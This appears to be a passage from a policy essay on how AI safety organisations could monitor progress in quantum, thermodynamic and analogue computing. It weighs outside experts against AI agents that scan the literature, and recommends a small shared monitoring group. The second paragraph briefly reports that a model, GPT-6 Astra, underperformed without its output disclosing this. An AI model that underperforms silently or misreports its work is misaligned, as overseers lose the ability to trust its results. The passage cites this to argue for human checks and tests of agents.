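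Relying on outside experts is the cheapest option. An organisation can read DARPA's announcements, Epoch AI's data and the annual survey of quantum experts, and call a physicist when something looks important. But many of the best-informed people work for companies with something to sell, and no outside expert has a duty to warn a safety group. This approach works reasonably well for quantum computing, which many people follow publicly, but badly for thermodynamic or analogue chips, where most of the information comes from their makers.

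AI agents can reduce the cost of all four arrangements. Zhang and colleagues' division of labour is a sensible starting point. Agents could search the literature each month, extract error rates and energy figures, and compare them with the triggers, while a person checked the sources behind any result that might lead to action. The check matters because a model can underperform without its output disclosing this, as happened with GPT-6 Astra. A shared group could test its agents by slipping in old papers that should have set off a trigger and counting how many the agents caught.

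Most AI safety organisations would probably do best to share a group of one or two people, with reviews commissioned when a trigger occurs. Epoch AI would be a natural host because it already collects much of the data. A government institute could be a better host if agencies keep restricting research on AI and cryptography, since its staff could get security clearances. If nobody funds a group, one organisation could start with one 100-hour review and publish it for the others.
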